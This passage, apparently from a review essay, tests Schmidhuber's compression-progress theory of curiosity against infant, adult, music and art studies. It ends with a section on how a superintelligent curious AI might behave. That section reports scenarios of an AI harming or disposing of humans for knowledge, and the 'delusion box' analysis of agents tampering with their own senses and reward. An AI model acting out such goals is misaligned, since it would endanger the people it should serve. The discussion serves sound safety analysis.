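The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in squared complexity multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05 (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants saw toys pop up from three boxes, and the factor was 1.31 or 1.43, depending on whether the model accounted for which toy had just appeared. These analyses did not account for differences between individual infants. According to *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, which extended the research to sounds, a later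 analysis found the same pattern within individual infants.

The table compares three events in the first experiment, with all values in bits. The calculations start from the same belief as Kidd and colleagues' model, that every probability of seeing the toy is equally likely. As with the coin tosses earlier, compression progress is measured by comparing the old and new predictions on the whole sequence.

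| First ten reveals | Next reveal | Code length | Information gain | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy every time | Toy | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Toy every time | Empty box | 3.58 | 0.55 | −0.27 |
| Toy five times, empty box five times | Toy | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The third event is the closest to what held the infants' attention best, but neither measure of learning is highest there. Information gain is highest for the unexpected empty box, and compression progress is highest for the toy that appears yet again. Infants tended to look away from both. A sequence with even odds also stays at about one bit per event, while the amount left to learn from it shrinks toward zero.

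So the experiment supports a preference for medium complexity, but it fits the learning theories only with further assumptions. For example, Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants may take a very surprising event as a sign that they won't be able to learn the sequence. Infants could then expect less future progress, even though an ideal learner would have learned a lot from the surprise.

Studies of eye movements give a different result for surprising events. In 2005, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi linked shifts of gaze to Bayesian surprise, their name for information gain. Schmidhuber cites this work as evidence that the 1995 version of his theory explains some shifts of human attention. The two findings are compatible, because people can look at an unexpected event and then quickly look away. But where people look first is weak evidence of whether they will stay interested while their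 predictions improve.

The level of complexity people prefer also changes with age and experience. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites several studies in which older infants preferred more complex displays than younger ones did. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports a similar shift as people gain experience with the material. Schmidhuber's theory would predict this, since a learner who has mastered simple patterns can make no more progress on them. The theory that people prefer medium complexity would predict it too, provided that complexity depends on what the observer already knows.

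### Patterns that infants cannot learn

A more direct test is to give infants something they can't learn, as Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011) did in *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain' by attending more to learnable than unlearnable linguistic patterns*. They define a learnable pattern as one that lets the learner compress the data, which makes their experiments especially relevant to Schmidhuber's theory.

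They played Russian words to 17-month-olds who heard mostly English at home. Feminine words had the endings "-oj" and "-u", and masculine words had "-ya" and "-yem". In the learnable set, some words also had a clue just before the ending, "k" for feminine words and "tel" for masculine ones. The other set had the same endings without these clues. A short rule describes that set too, but in decades of earlier experiments neither infants nor adults had managed to learn patterns of this kind.

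A second experiment used a set with no rule to find. It mixed ordinary Russian words with the same words after the two genders had swapped endings, so any word could take any ending. The learnable set contained only the swapped version. Each of the four groups had 15 infants, and the table shows the average time each group took to lose interest. Gerken and colleagues counted an infant as having lost interest when its time looking at the display over four trials fell below half its starting level.

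| | Learnable set | Unlearnable set |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, trials | 22.9 | 14.9 |
| Experiment 1, seconds | 150 | 84 |
| Experiment 2, trials | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Experiment 2, seconds | 115 | 64 |

These are large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations in trials and 1.2 in seconds.

The traditional explanation for a loss of interest is habituation, in which infants look at something until they have stored it in memory. In the simplest version of this account, infants should spend longer on a set with more to store. The unlearnable set in the second experiment had twice as many words as the learnable one, yet infants spent just over half as long on it.

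It is harder to rule out that infants simply like regular speech, whether or not they are getting better at predicting it. Gerken and colleagues knew from earlier work that infants of this age could learn the first set, but they did not measure how the infants in these experiments improved. In the second experiment, 30 infants finished and another 23 cried or became fussy and dropped out. If bored infants were more likely to drop out, the averages could be misleading.

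Francesco Poli and colleagues have since studied exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. Bownds (2026) reproduces their abstract in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*. They built the infants' way of exploring into neural networks, which chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practice under physical constraints like those of a brain. The networks developed complex structures and abilities. This suggests that infant-like curiosity is useful to a learner, but whether infants are following their own progress is a separate question.

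### Adults with a task they cannot learn

Adults can choose between activities, which makes it easier to compare theories. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people to guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. In three of the four monster families, a rule determined each monster's preference from its appearance. In the fourth, the computer chose the preferred food at random each time, so nobody could learn to predict it.

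Each participant first made 15 guesses for each family and then 250 more for whichever families they chose, learning after each guess whether it was right. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and the others were given no such goal. The table shows how participants in each group divided their 250 guesses.

| What determined the preferred food | No goal | Told to learn for a test |
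|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 33% | 21% |
| One of two features | 21% | 19% |
| Two features in combination | 22% | 23% |
| Chance | 23% | 37% |

Neither group followed only its own learning progress. People without a goal spent the most time on the easiest family, while those who expected a test spent the most time on the random one, perhaps because their low success rate suggested that they needed more practice. Even so, about three in ten of the people without a goal mastered all three learnable families.

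To find out whether progress had any influence, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices. The attractiveness of a family is

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at that family, and LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later attempts. The weights w_PC and w_LP describe how much each matters to that person. The higher a family's U, the more likely the model is to choose it.

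Even after a penalty for the extra term, the model with both terms beat the models with only one for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others. The average improvement was modest. For a typical choice, the two-term model gave the family that the person picked a probability of about 38%, compared with about 36% for the better single-term model and 25% for random guessing.

The weights provide less support for Schmidhuber's theory. On a normalized scale, the average weight on progress was 0.08 for people without a goal and 0.06 for those who expected a test, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. With averages so close to zero and such a wide spread, many people must have had negative weights, so they tended to avoid families they were getting better at. Progress helps predict what people will do, but the study doesn't show that most people seek it.

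People who did seek progress learned more. Ten and colleagues compared people whose choices depended mainly on progress with people who mainly preferred low success rates. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second group, which spent more of its time on the random family. Schmidhuber and Oudeyer would predict this advantage. However, people chose their own strategies, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly they learned.

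### Progress and novelty together

People's decisions about when to stop an activity and what to do next may depend on different things. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) examined both decisions in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. Participants explored environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. The more progress they were making in an environment, the more likely they were to stay. When they left, their choice of the next one depended on how much progress they expected to make there and how novel it looked.

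Four-year-olds show a similar combination. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 children guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children could switch to a different character whenever they liked. They preferred characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress, and children with a stronger preference for progress also learned better.

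*Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that group averages can hide what motivates individuals, since people vary widely in how much they explore. The weights in the monster game show how serious this can be.

It is also unclear what kind of progress people respond to. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the formula psychologists use may be a poor guide to exploration, and recommend absolute learning progress, which also counts declines. An experimenter could test the two formulas by secretly changing the rule of a game that people have mastered, so that their success rate suddenly falls. People should leave the game if they respond only to improvement, but stay and investigate if they respond to any change. Chartouny and colleagues agree that new experiments are needed to tell the possible interpretations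 apart.

Some evidence favors novelty over learning. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared models in which people seek novelty with models in which they seek information gain, among others, and concluded that novelty drives human exploration when outcomes are partly random. They also suggest that people balance novelty against external rewards according to how optimistic they are about finding something better, which may explain why people sometimes keep exploring even as the returns diminish.

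*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that the effort people expected to make had no effect on how curious they were. This is another difficulty for Schmidhuber, who expects a learner to get bored with data that would take more work to compress than other data. People may still take effort into account when deciding whether to act on their curiosity.

### Play in an open world

Most of these experiments offer only a few activities, but in Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft, players can gather materials, build tools, find food and fight. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared how adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents explored the game. According to a 2025 version of the paper, 24 adults and 26 children played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score.

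Lidayan and colleagues calculated three quantities from each player's record. The first is entropy, which measures the variety of situations the player has been in:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time the player spent in situation s. The second is information gain, which they approximated from the number of times the player had tried each action in each situation. If N is that number, the information accumulated is log(1 + N). With logarithms to base 2, the first attempt adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42.

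The third quantity is empowerment, which measures how much influence a player has over what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the player's action A and the following situation S′:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

If four buttons reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. It is zero if all four have the same effect, or if each produces a random result from the same set. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has no reason to keep changing the channel on a noisy television. Lidayan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people seek empowerment in Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements. Players preferred combinations that opened up more possibilities later.

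In Crafter, players who scored higher on each of the three measures also tended to get further in the game. For children, the relationship was weaker for information gain than for the other two. The 2025 version had found no significant relationship for information gain, and suggested that players could score highly on it by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing. The approximation has this weakness because it counts attempts, not how much the player learned from them.

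Some of the correlation with entropy and empowerment may be built into the method. The definition of a situation includes the items a player carries, so a player who makes a new tool automatically enters a new situation. Making tools is also one way to get further in the game.

Entropy rose quickly at first and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues interpret this as players seeking novelty early on and control later. But the agents, each trained on a fixed reward, showed the same pattern, so it may result from how the game works, without any change in what the players want.

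The study did not measure learning progress, so it can't show whether players preferred activities at which they were improving. It also compared players' totals with their achievements instead of trying to predict each choice, which Ten and colleagues had done. One finding in the 2025 version suggests that goals matter. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who stated goals more often tended to reach more of the game's milestones, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues regard this as preliminary.

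### Can people sense their own progress?

To seek progress, a person has to be able to detect it. Participants in the monster game could detect it by remembering which guesses were right, but chance can hide a real improvement, as it could in the Minecraft curriculum. With 15 attempts and a success rate of about half, the standard error of the measured change is about 26 percentage points. People who sense their progress more accurately than this must be using something besides their remembered guesses, such as a feeling that they have begun to understand the rule.

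Some evidence suggests that people have such a feeling. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites research by Janet Metcalfe and colleagues suggesting that people are curious when they feel they are about to learn something. It also cites a finding by Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo that curiosity depends partly on whether people think further exploration would teach them anything. Both concern expected learning, which is closer to Herrmann and Schmidhuber's forecast of progress than to a reward for progress already made.

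Gerken and colleagues believe that infants have an implicit sense of progress, because nobody told the infants in their experiments whether they were learning. The infants distinguished patterns they could learn from patterns they couldn't, but they may have done so by noticing a regularity, without tracking how fast they were improving.

The evidence that people prefer medium complexity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer fast progress, though progress does seem to affect when they leave an activity. Ten and colleagues came close to Schmidhuber's own test because they recorded participants' choices and also asked them to rate their interest and progress. But they collected the ratings only before and after the 250 free choices, which was too rarely to show whether interest peaked when improvement was fastest.

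## Do people find beauty where the theory says?

Psychologists have collected far more pleasure ratings for music and pictures than for guessing games. These ratings offer another test of Schmidhuber's theory, which predicts that people's tastes depend on what they already know, and that they enjoy a work most while they are learning fastest and less as they master it.

Two older theories compete with this one. According to processing fluency theory, people enjoy mental ease itself, so they like things that are simple, typical or familiar. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people most like medium levels of complexity and novelty, so liking plotted against complexity forms an upside-down U. In a passage quoted in *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music*, he adds that repetition makes a difficult work less unpleasant, then pleasant, and finally a matter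 of indifference.

| | Processing fluency | Berlyne | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple patterns | Most liked | Liked little | Boring once known |
| Medium complexity, but no pattern to learn | Liked less than simple patterns | Most liked | Boring |
| A difficult piece heard many times | Liked more and more | Liked more, then less | Interesting only while predictions improve |

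Ratings of "liking" are hard to interpret here because Schmidhuber separates beauty from interest. A high rating for a familiar song doesn't contradict his theory, but people continuing to choose to hear it would be a bigger problem.

### A preference for medium complexity

In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019), Gold, Pearce and colleagues played 55 half-minute melodies to 43 people, who rated how much they liked each one. The melodies came from real pieces and all had the same synthetic flute sound. A statistical model trained on 903 folk songs and chorale tunes estimated each note's probability. The average code length of the notes measured how surprising a melody was. The code length that the model expected before each note measured the uncertainty.

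Liking followed an inverted U for both measures, but the curve for surprise was lopsided. It peaked at melodies about one standard deviation more predictable than average, so over most of the range people liked melodies more the more predictable they were. A straight line explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and allowing the line to curve raised this to 26.3%. A second study, with 27 other people and 12 melodies, found a more symmetrical curve. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* (Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallares, 2025) also found an inverted U, in two large samples.

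Vincent Cheung and colleagues found in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019) that listeners enjoyed a surprising chord if they had been fairly sure what was coming, and an expected chord if they had been unsure. The study used 80,000 chords from 745 American pop hits, with the lyrics and melodies removed, according to HealthDay's *When music takes a surprise turn listening pleasure follows* (2019).

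The first of these preferences is expected if people enjoy information gain, because a surprise usually changes a confident listener's beliefs a lot. The second is harder to explain this way, since listeners usually learn little from a chord that matches their best guess. Gold and colleagues found a similar tendency and suggest that predictable notes help listeners reduce their uncertainty in a confusing passage. But neither study measured whether listeners' predictions improved. In Cheung's brain scans, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, varied with uncertainty but not with the combination of uncertainty and surprise that predicted pleasure.

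Another result goes against the idea that people enjoy finding order after confusion. In *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression* (2024), listeners heard predictable chords that followed either other predictable chords or surprising ones in an uncertain context. They appreciated the sequence more when it was predictable throughout.

Berlyne's theory has a long record in music research, but many of the results that fit it also fit another theory. *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2017) reviewed 57 studies and judged 50 of them compatible with an inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. Gold and colleagues point out that only 15 found the full curve. The other 35 compatible studies found only part of it, such as liking that rose steadily with familiarity. Processing fluency theory predicts that too, so these studies don't favour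 either theory over the other.

An average curve can also misrepresent the individuals in a group. Suppose half of a group rates simple, medium and complex pictures at 6, 5 and 1, while the other half rates them at 1, 5 and 6. The averages are 3.5, 5 and 3.5, an inverted U, although nobody likes the medium pictures best. *Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016) reports a similar result from 30 people who rated computer-generated gray images. One group liked the images less as complexity increased and another liked them more, and combining the two groups produced the inverted U.

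Gold and colleagues also fitted a curve to each listener's ratings. It bent downward for 31 of the 43 people in their first study and 23 of the 27 in their second. This is some evidence that individuals show the pattern, but a curve can bend downward without peaking in the middle, as it would for successive ratings of 6, 5 and 1.

### Taste and knowledge

In *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, Kathios, Sachs and colleagues (2024) studied listeners who had almost no relevant knowledge by writing melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale, which no established musical culture uses. Most scales repeat at the octave, where the frequency doubles, but this one repeats where the frequency triples and has 13 steps in between. In a typical study, people heard some melodies twice and others up to 16 times over about 22 minutes. They then rated these melodies,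 some new ones, and altered versions whose endings broke the rules of the scale.

Across nine studies with 1,185 people, listeners came to prefer melodies they had heard more often and endings they could predict. The results were similar in China and the United States. According to PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research*, the more often people had heard a melody, the more a wrong ending reduced their liking for it. These tastes must have depended on what the listeners had just learned. However, fluency explains the preference for endings they had learned to predict at least as easily as compression progress does.

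It is less clear whether knowledge makes people want more complexity, as Schmidhuber expects. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* cites several studies in which musical training changed the level of complexity listeners preferred. But in Gold's first study, more musically sophisticated people tended to prefer more predictable melodies. Preferences may also depend on how much someone enjoys music. In *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia* (2024), people who found music more rewarding preferred more complex rhythms, though the correlation was only 0.2.

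Vessel, Frankel and colleagues trained 24 people to tell Henri Martin's paintings from Alfred Sisley's (*Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal*, 2025). On a later day, the participants rated 80 paintings, including some from the training. They tended to find a painting more appealing if they rated it as unique (a correlation of 0.33) and slightly more appealing if it seemed familiar (0.15). This fits the researchers' idea that people like things at the edge of what they know. But the participants rated the paintings after training had ended, so the study can't show whether appeal was greatest when they were learning fastest.

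### Hearing it again

In Gold's second study, people heard the same 12 melodies seven times in one sitting and came to like them less. Schmidhuber and Berlyne would both expect this if the melodies were easy to master. They would also expect the preferred level of complexity to rise, since listeners should tire of the simplest melodies first. The preferred level did not change significantly, although an experiment with so few melodies could have missed a small change.

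Over a longer period, liking tends to rise with repetition instead. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, had people listen to 40 pieces 28 times each over about four weeks. Experts had sorted the pieces into four levels of complexity, and liking kept rising at every level. Chmiel and Schubert, in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, played five pieces to 94 people ten times over three weeks, and liking again rose with familiarity. The listeners in Gold's study may just have been tired of hearing the same melodies for some 40 minutes.

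Fluency theory predicts this steady rise. Schmidhuber could reply that listeners kept noticing new details, but in the simplest pieces they should have run out of new details long before the 28th hearing. Listeners may also have forgotten parts of a piece between sessions and enjoyed relearning them. Relearning could have kept the reward from disappearing, but each hearing should leave less to relearn, so it doesn't explain why liking grew.

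Fluency theory doesn't easily explain how people rate music they find extremely difficult. *Emptying rooms*, by Chmiel and Schubert, mentions a few studies in which ratings of such music stayed close to the minimum on later hearings. Schmidhuber's theory explains this better, because a listener who can't find any pattern makes no compression progress.

Pictures provide a test on a much shorter timescale. In *Beauty at a glance* (2017), people continuously rated their pleasure while looking at images for 1 to 30 seconds. Their pleasure settled at a steady level that did not depend on how long they looked. If the pleasure came from learning, we would expect it to fade as they took in the picture, though half a minute may be too short for that.

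*A computational model of aesthetic value* (Brielmann and Dayan, 2021) lists facts that any theory must explain, including that people choose the same experiences over and over. This is the clearest conflict with Schmidhuber's theory, in which mastery ends the reward. Memories and other outside rewards may explain some of these choices, and Looks's idea that people avoid using up a work too quickly may explain why they space out the repeats. But the theory needs such additions to explain repeated listening, one of the most ordinary ways people enjoy music.

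### A model that values both ease and progress

Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan propose that people value an experience both for being easy to process now and for preparing them to process later ones. In a simplified form, with the weights left out, their model is

value = r + ΔV

Here r measures fluency and is the log-probability that the observer's current model assigns to the experience. V is the average r the observer can expect from future experiences, and ΔV is the change in V as the observer learns.

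Suppose a listener expects chord A 80% of the time and chord B 20%, but the music they will hear in the long run contains both equally often. Each chord moves their expectations a quarter of the way toward it. With base-2 logarithms, hearing A gives an r of −0.32 and a ΔV of −0.16, while hearing B gives an r of −2.32 and a ΔV of 0.29. Chord A is easy to process but leaves the listener slightly worse prepared for future music, while B is harder to process but leaves them better prepared. Which chord they like more depends on how much weight they give to ease and to learning.

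Both terms have close counterparts in Schmidhuber's theory. The first, r, is the negative of the experience's code length, which is how he defines its beauty. The second, ΔV, is the number of bits that learning is expected to save on each future experience. If the mix of experiences stays the same, and we ignore the length of the model itself, ΔV equals compression progress divided by the number of past experiences.

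Schmidhuber's theory and Brielmann and Dayan's model differ when the future is unlike the past. Someone who learns to follow a style of music they never expect to hear again makes compression progress, but the learning does not increase V, the model's expected future reward. The two theories also differ when there is nothing left to learn. Schmidhuber's reward is then zero, but the model's immediate reward, r, is still high, so a familiar song can go on giving pleasure.

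The model also allows for boredom. Repetition makes something easier to process, but it can also make the observer's expectations less accurate for everything else they are likely to encounter. DFG's *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), the final report on Brielmann's project, says that a simple version of the model reproduces the usual effect of repeated exposure, in which liking rises for a certain number of encounters, then declines.

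*Modelling individual aesthetic judgements over time* (Brielmann, Berentelg and Dayan, 2024) tested the model on 59 people who rated 55 dog images made by blending photographs. The median correlation between the model and a person's ratings was 0.65, compared with 0.01 for predictions from the group's average ratings. The model also explained 17% more of the variation when it received the images in the order the person had seen them than in random order.

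The effect of order suggests that people's tastes changed as they learned about the images. It doesn't show that they enjoyed the learning, because learning also changes r by making similar images easier to process. The effect may also be limited to sets of similar pictures. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (2023) found that order didn't affect people's beauty judgments when the items were varied.

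### Does learning cause the pleasure?

A more direct approach is to help people understand a work and see whether they like it more. *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty* (Duan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that did this, with 1,127 people in total. In the first, 519 people without art training rated eight paintings before and after one of four tasks. Some wrote down what they thought each painting meant, and others read an expert's short interpretation. The rest either saw each painting nine times for one second or looked at it while writing about something unrelated.

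Reducing uncertainty increased people's appreciation and relieved their boredom, and writing their own interpretation worked best. This is among the better evidence for Schmidhuber's theory, because it concerns a change in understanding. However, participants reported their own uncertainty, and their interpretations did not have to be correct. In the second study, people appreciated the paintings that caused the most uncertainty more when they made up stories related to themselves. Such a story might make a painting feel clearer without helping the viewer predict or encode anything in it.

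People don't always need a solution to enjoy a puzzle. Duan and colleagues describe research on the "Aesthetic Aha", the pleasure of suddenly seeing a hidden order. They also cite a study in which viewers did not always prefer the works they found easier to solve. Its researchers proposed that continuing to think about an ambiguous work can be rewarding in itself.

When an unexpected sound interrupts a regular series, the brain's electrical response changes in a way that many researchers interpret as a sign of learning. *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* reports experiments in which this response was larger for chords that people liked more. The response also followed information gain more closely for those chords, and people were better at remembering the intervals they preferred.

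This connects pleasure with learning, but the pleasure may come first. In *Preferred music listening is associated with perceptual learning enhancement* (2022), people listened to music and then heard a series of sounds, some of them unexpected. Their responses to the unexpected sounds were larger after music they preferred. If liking something puts the brain in a better state for learning, pleasure and learning will occur together even if learning produces no pleasure. None of these experiments tracked both people's pleasure and how quickly their predictions improved throughout a piece, so they don't show whether pleasure peaks when predictions improve fastest.

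### Jokes

Schmidhuber supports his account of humor with examples rather than experiments. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (2023) notes that Brielmann and Dayan's model doesn't cover pleasures such as plot and character, but suggests that wit may please people by compressing information. It quotes Samuel Johnson's description of wit as the "discovery of occult resemblances in things apparently unlike". This idea is close to Schmidhuber's account of jokes, but the paper argues for it without testing it.

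One could test the idea by using a language model to estimate how many bits a punch line takes to encode, first without a hint about the hidden connection and then with one. If Schmidhuber is right, the jokes with the largest drop should be the funniest, at least among jokes that people understand equally quickly.

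## What would a capable agent with this drive do?

In people, curiosity competes with hunger, fear and affection. Schmidhuber and Elon Musk have predicted how machines smarter than people would behave if curiosity were a main goal or the only one. Both expect people to be safe, but for different reasons.

### Two hopeful predictions

In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber said that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" until they understood life and civilization. After that, he expects them to care more about other AIs and to move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. As an analogy, he said that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, though he conceded that humans have accidentally wiped out many other species.

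He has kept to this view, with shifts of emphasis. In *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for Scientific American, he wrote that some AIs would stay fascinated with life as long as they didn't fully understand it, but most would prefer the opportunities in space. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, just as anyone loses interest in something they understand. According to the show notes for *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he also expects AI scientists to be motivated to protect life. *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he suggested in a May 2026 lecture that humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence rather than its final stage.

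Musk made his prediction in July 2023, when his AI company xAI was new. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk wanted a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe, and he thought it would favor people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence of such flips. He adds that a curious AI could flip too, and sterilize the Earth because it prefers moon dust to cities.

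Musk didn't spell out his steps, but the argument needs something like these:

1. The AI will arrange the world so that it has the most interesting things to study.
2. People are more interesting than anything the AI could put in their place.
3. An AI that wants to study people will keep them alive and well.

The argument that an AI with this drive would keep people alive and well depends almost entirely on two claims, that nothing is more interesting to it than people and that it would look after what it studies. Critics have attacked both.

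Schmidhuber's argument doesn't require lasting interest:

1. AIs will protect life until they understand it.
2. By then, they will mostly want things that are in space.
3. Agents fight only when they want the same things.

Schmidhuber's argument that people and AIs will have no reason to fight is weakest in its claim about space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI would lose very little by leaving it alone. But an AI that no longer cares about life would also gain nothing by leaving it alone. It would start out on Earth, and would have to build its first factories and rockets from what is here. Schmidhuber's concession about accidental extinctions matters more than his example of frogs, because people have driven species extinct when all they wanted was the land those species lived on.

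### Why interest may not protect people

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group.

The mathematics of curiosity supports him, because neither information gain nor compression progress includes a term for the subject's welfare. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that some chemical shortens human lives. If nobody swallows the chemical, the AI's observations are equally likely whether or not it is harmful, so the AI learns nothing about the question. Feeding it to half of a city could give the AI up to one bit of information. The conclusion that the AI would run the experiment assumes that it has no other goal to hold it back, which is how Alexander reads Musk's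 plan.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise another objection, about resources, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. The argument assumes that the AI will use its resources in whatever way lets it learn the most, and that it would learn more by using them for something other than keeping people.

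Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars doesn't address this. Suppose that the AI learns 1 bit a day from a desert, 100 from a city, and 200 from a laboratory built from the city's materials. The city is far more interesting than the desert, but the AI will still replace the city with the laboratory. Alexander imagines the AI dissecting a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then running simulations, perhaps crude ones.

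Nobody can calculate how much an AI would learn from people or from the alternatives, so the premise that something else would teach it more is a judgment. The premise is plausible, because people would have to be more informative than everything else the AI knows how to build. A defender of Musk could reply that nobody can rerun the history of life on Earth in a laboratory, so destroying that life would destroy irreplaceable data. This gives a curious AI a good reason to be careful at first, but a weaker reason to keep people once it has recorded them in detail. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone and then dispose of the originals.

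The AI may also lose interest in people. Schmidhuber himself says that, on his theory, it must lose interest in anything it comes to understand completely. People would keep doing new things, but an AI that had worked out the general principles might find the remaining details no more compressible than a list of passwords. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to testing how long rats would struggle before they drowned. This objection weakens Musk's plan more than Schmidhuber's prediction, because Musk's plan depends on people staying interesting forever.

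Alexander's last objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training can reward behavior that looks curious, but many goals would produce that behavior. An AI might explore Mayan ruins and Neptune's moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this most reliably by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have an extreme case that people would find very boring, just as compression progress has Yudkowsky's encryption device.

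This difficulty applies to any goal, but Alexander thinks curiosity is a worse choice than obedience. His reason is that an owner can order an obedient AI to be curious and later to stop, while an AI that is curious above all else has no reason to stop.

### An agent that can fool its own senses

Pure curiosity does have one attractive property. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent can program the box to change its observations before they reach it. The box stands for any way a capable agent might tamper with its own sensors or reward signal. They consider four kinds of idealized agent.

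| What the agent seeks | What the box can give it |
|---|---|
| Reward | The maximum reward at every step |
| A goal defined by observations | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Correct predictions | A series that it can always predict |
| Knowledge | Nothing, since the agent wrote the output itself |

The first three agents use the box. For the reward-seeker, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that it brings full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

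P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.5, the agent has to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists. A goal-seeker can be much less sure, because its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If the goal takes 20 steps to achieve and one step to fake, a probability of about one in 500,000 that the box exists is enough.

The knowledge-seeker wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it is considering 1,024 equally likely worlds, all of which contain a delusion box. Observations it fakes with the box are consistent with all of them, so they rule out none. Genuine observations can reduce the possibilities to one, a gain of 10 bits. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box, and that it may be the most suitable design for a general AI.

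Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows which world it is in when it chooses its actions, though they expect a learning version to behave similarly. The knowledge-seeker is the Square agent, which stopped exploring when Aslanides and colleagues put a source of noise in its maze. Ring and Orseau's worlds are deterministic, but if the box could toss coins, this agent would have a reason to watch them, while KL-KSA, which seeks information gain, would not.

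Compression progress offers less protection, because the agent could use the box to carry out Yudkowsky's encryption trick.

Bill Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent can avoid self-deception without curiosity if it judges outcomes by its model of the world. Faking an observation doesn't improve the world that the model describes, so the agent has no reason to do it. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has more basic problems than self-deception, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

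Ring and Orseau also ask what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box supplies maximum reward for as long as the agent's code stays intact. The knowledge-seeker also has to stay intact to keep learning, but it must do more than survive, because survival by itself teaches it nothing.

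A knowledge-seeking agent that refuses to deceive itself keeps its attention on the real world, where its actions can affect people. Ring and Orseau show that such an agent would do what its designers specified, but whether that is good for anyone else depends on which experiments it runs.

### Exploring until something breaks

Curiosity can also be dangerous by accident. Many proofs about reinforcement learning assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake. Sun and colleagues assumed this for their planning agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption and prove that an agent that explores thoroughly will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

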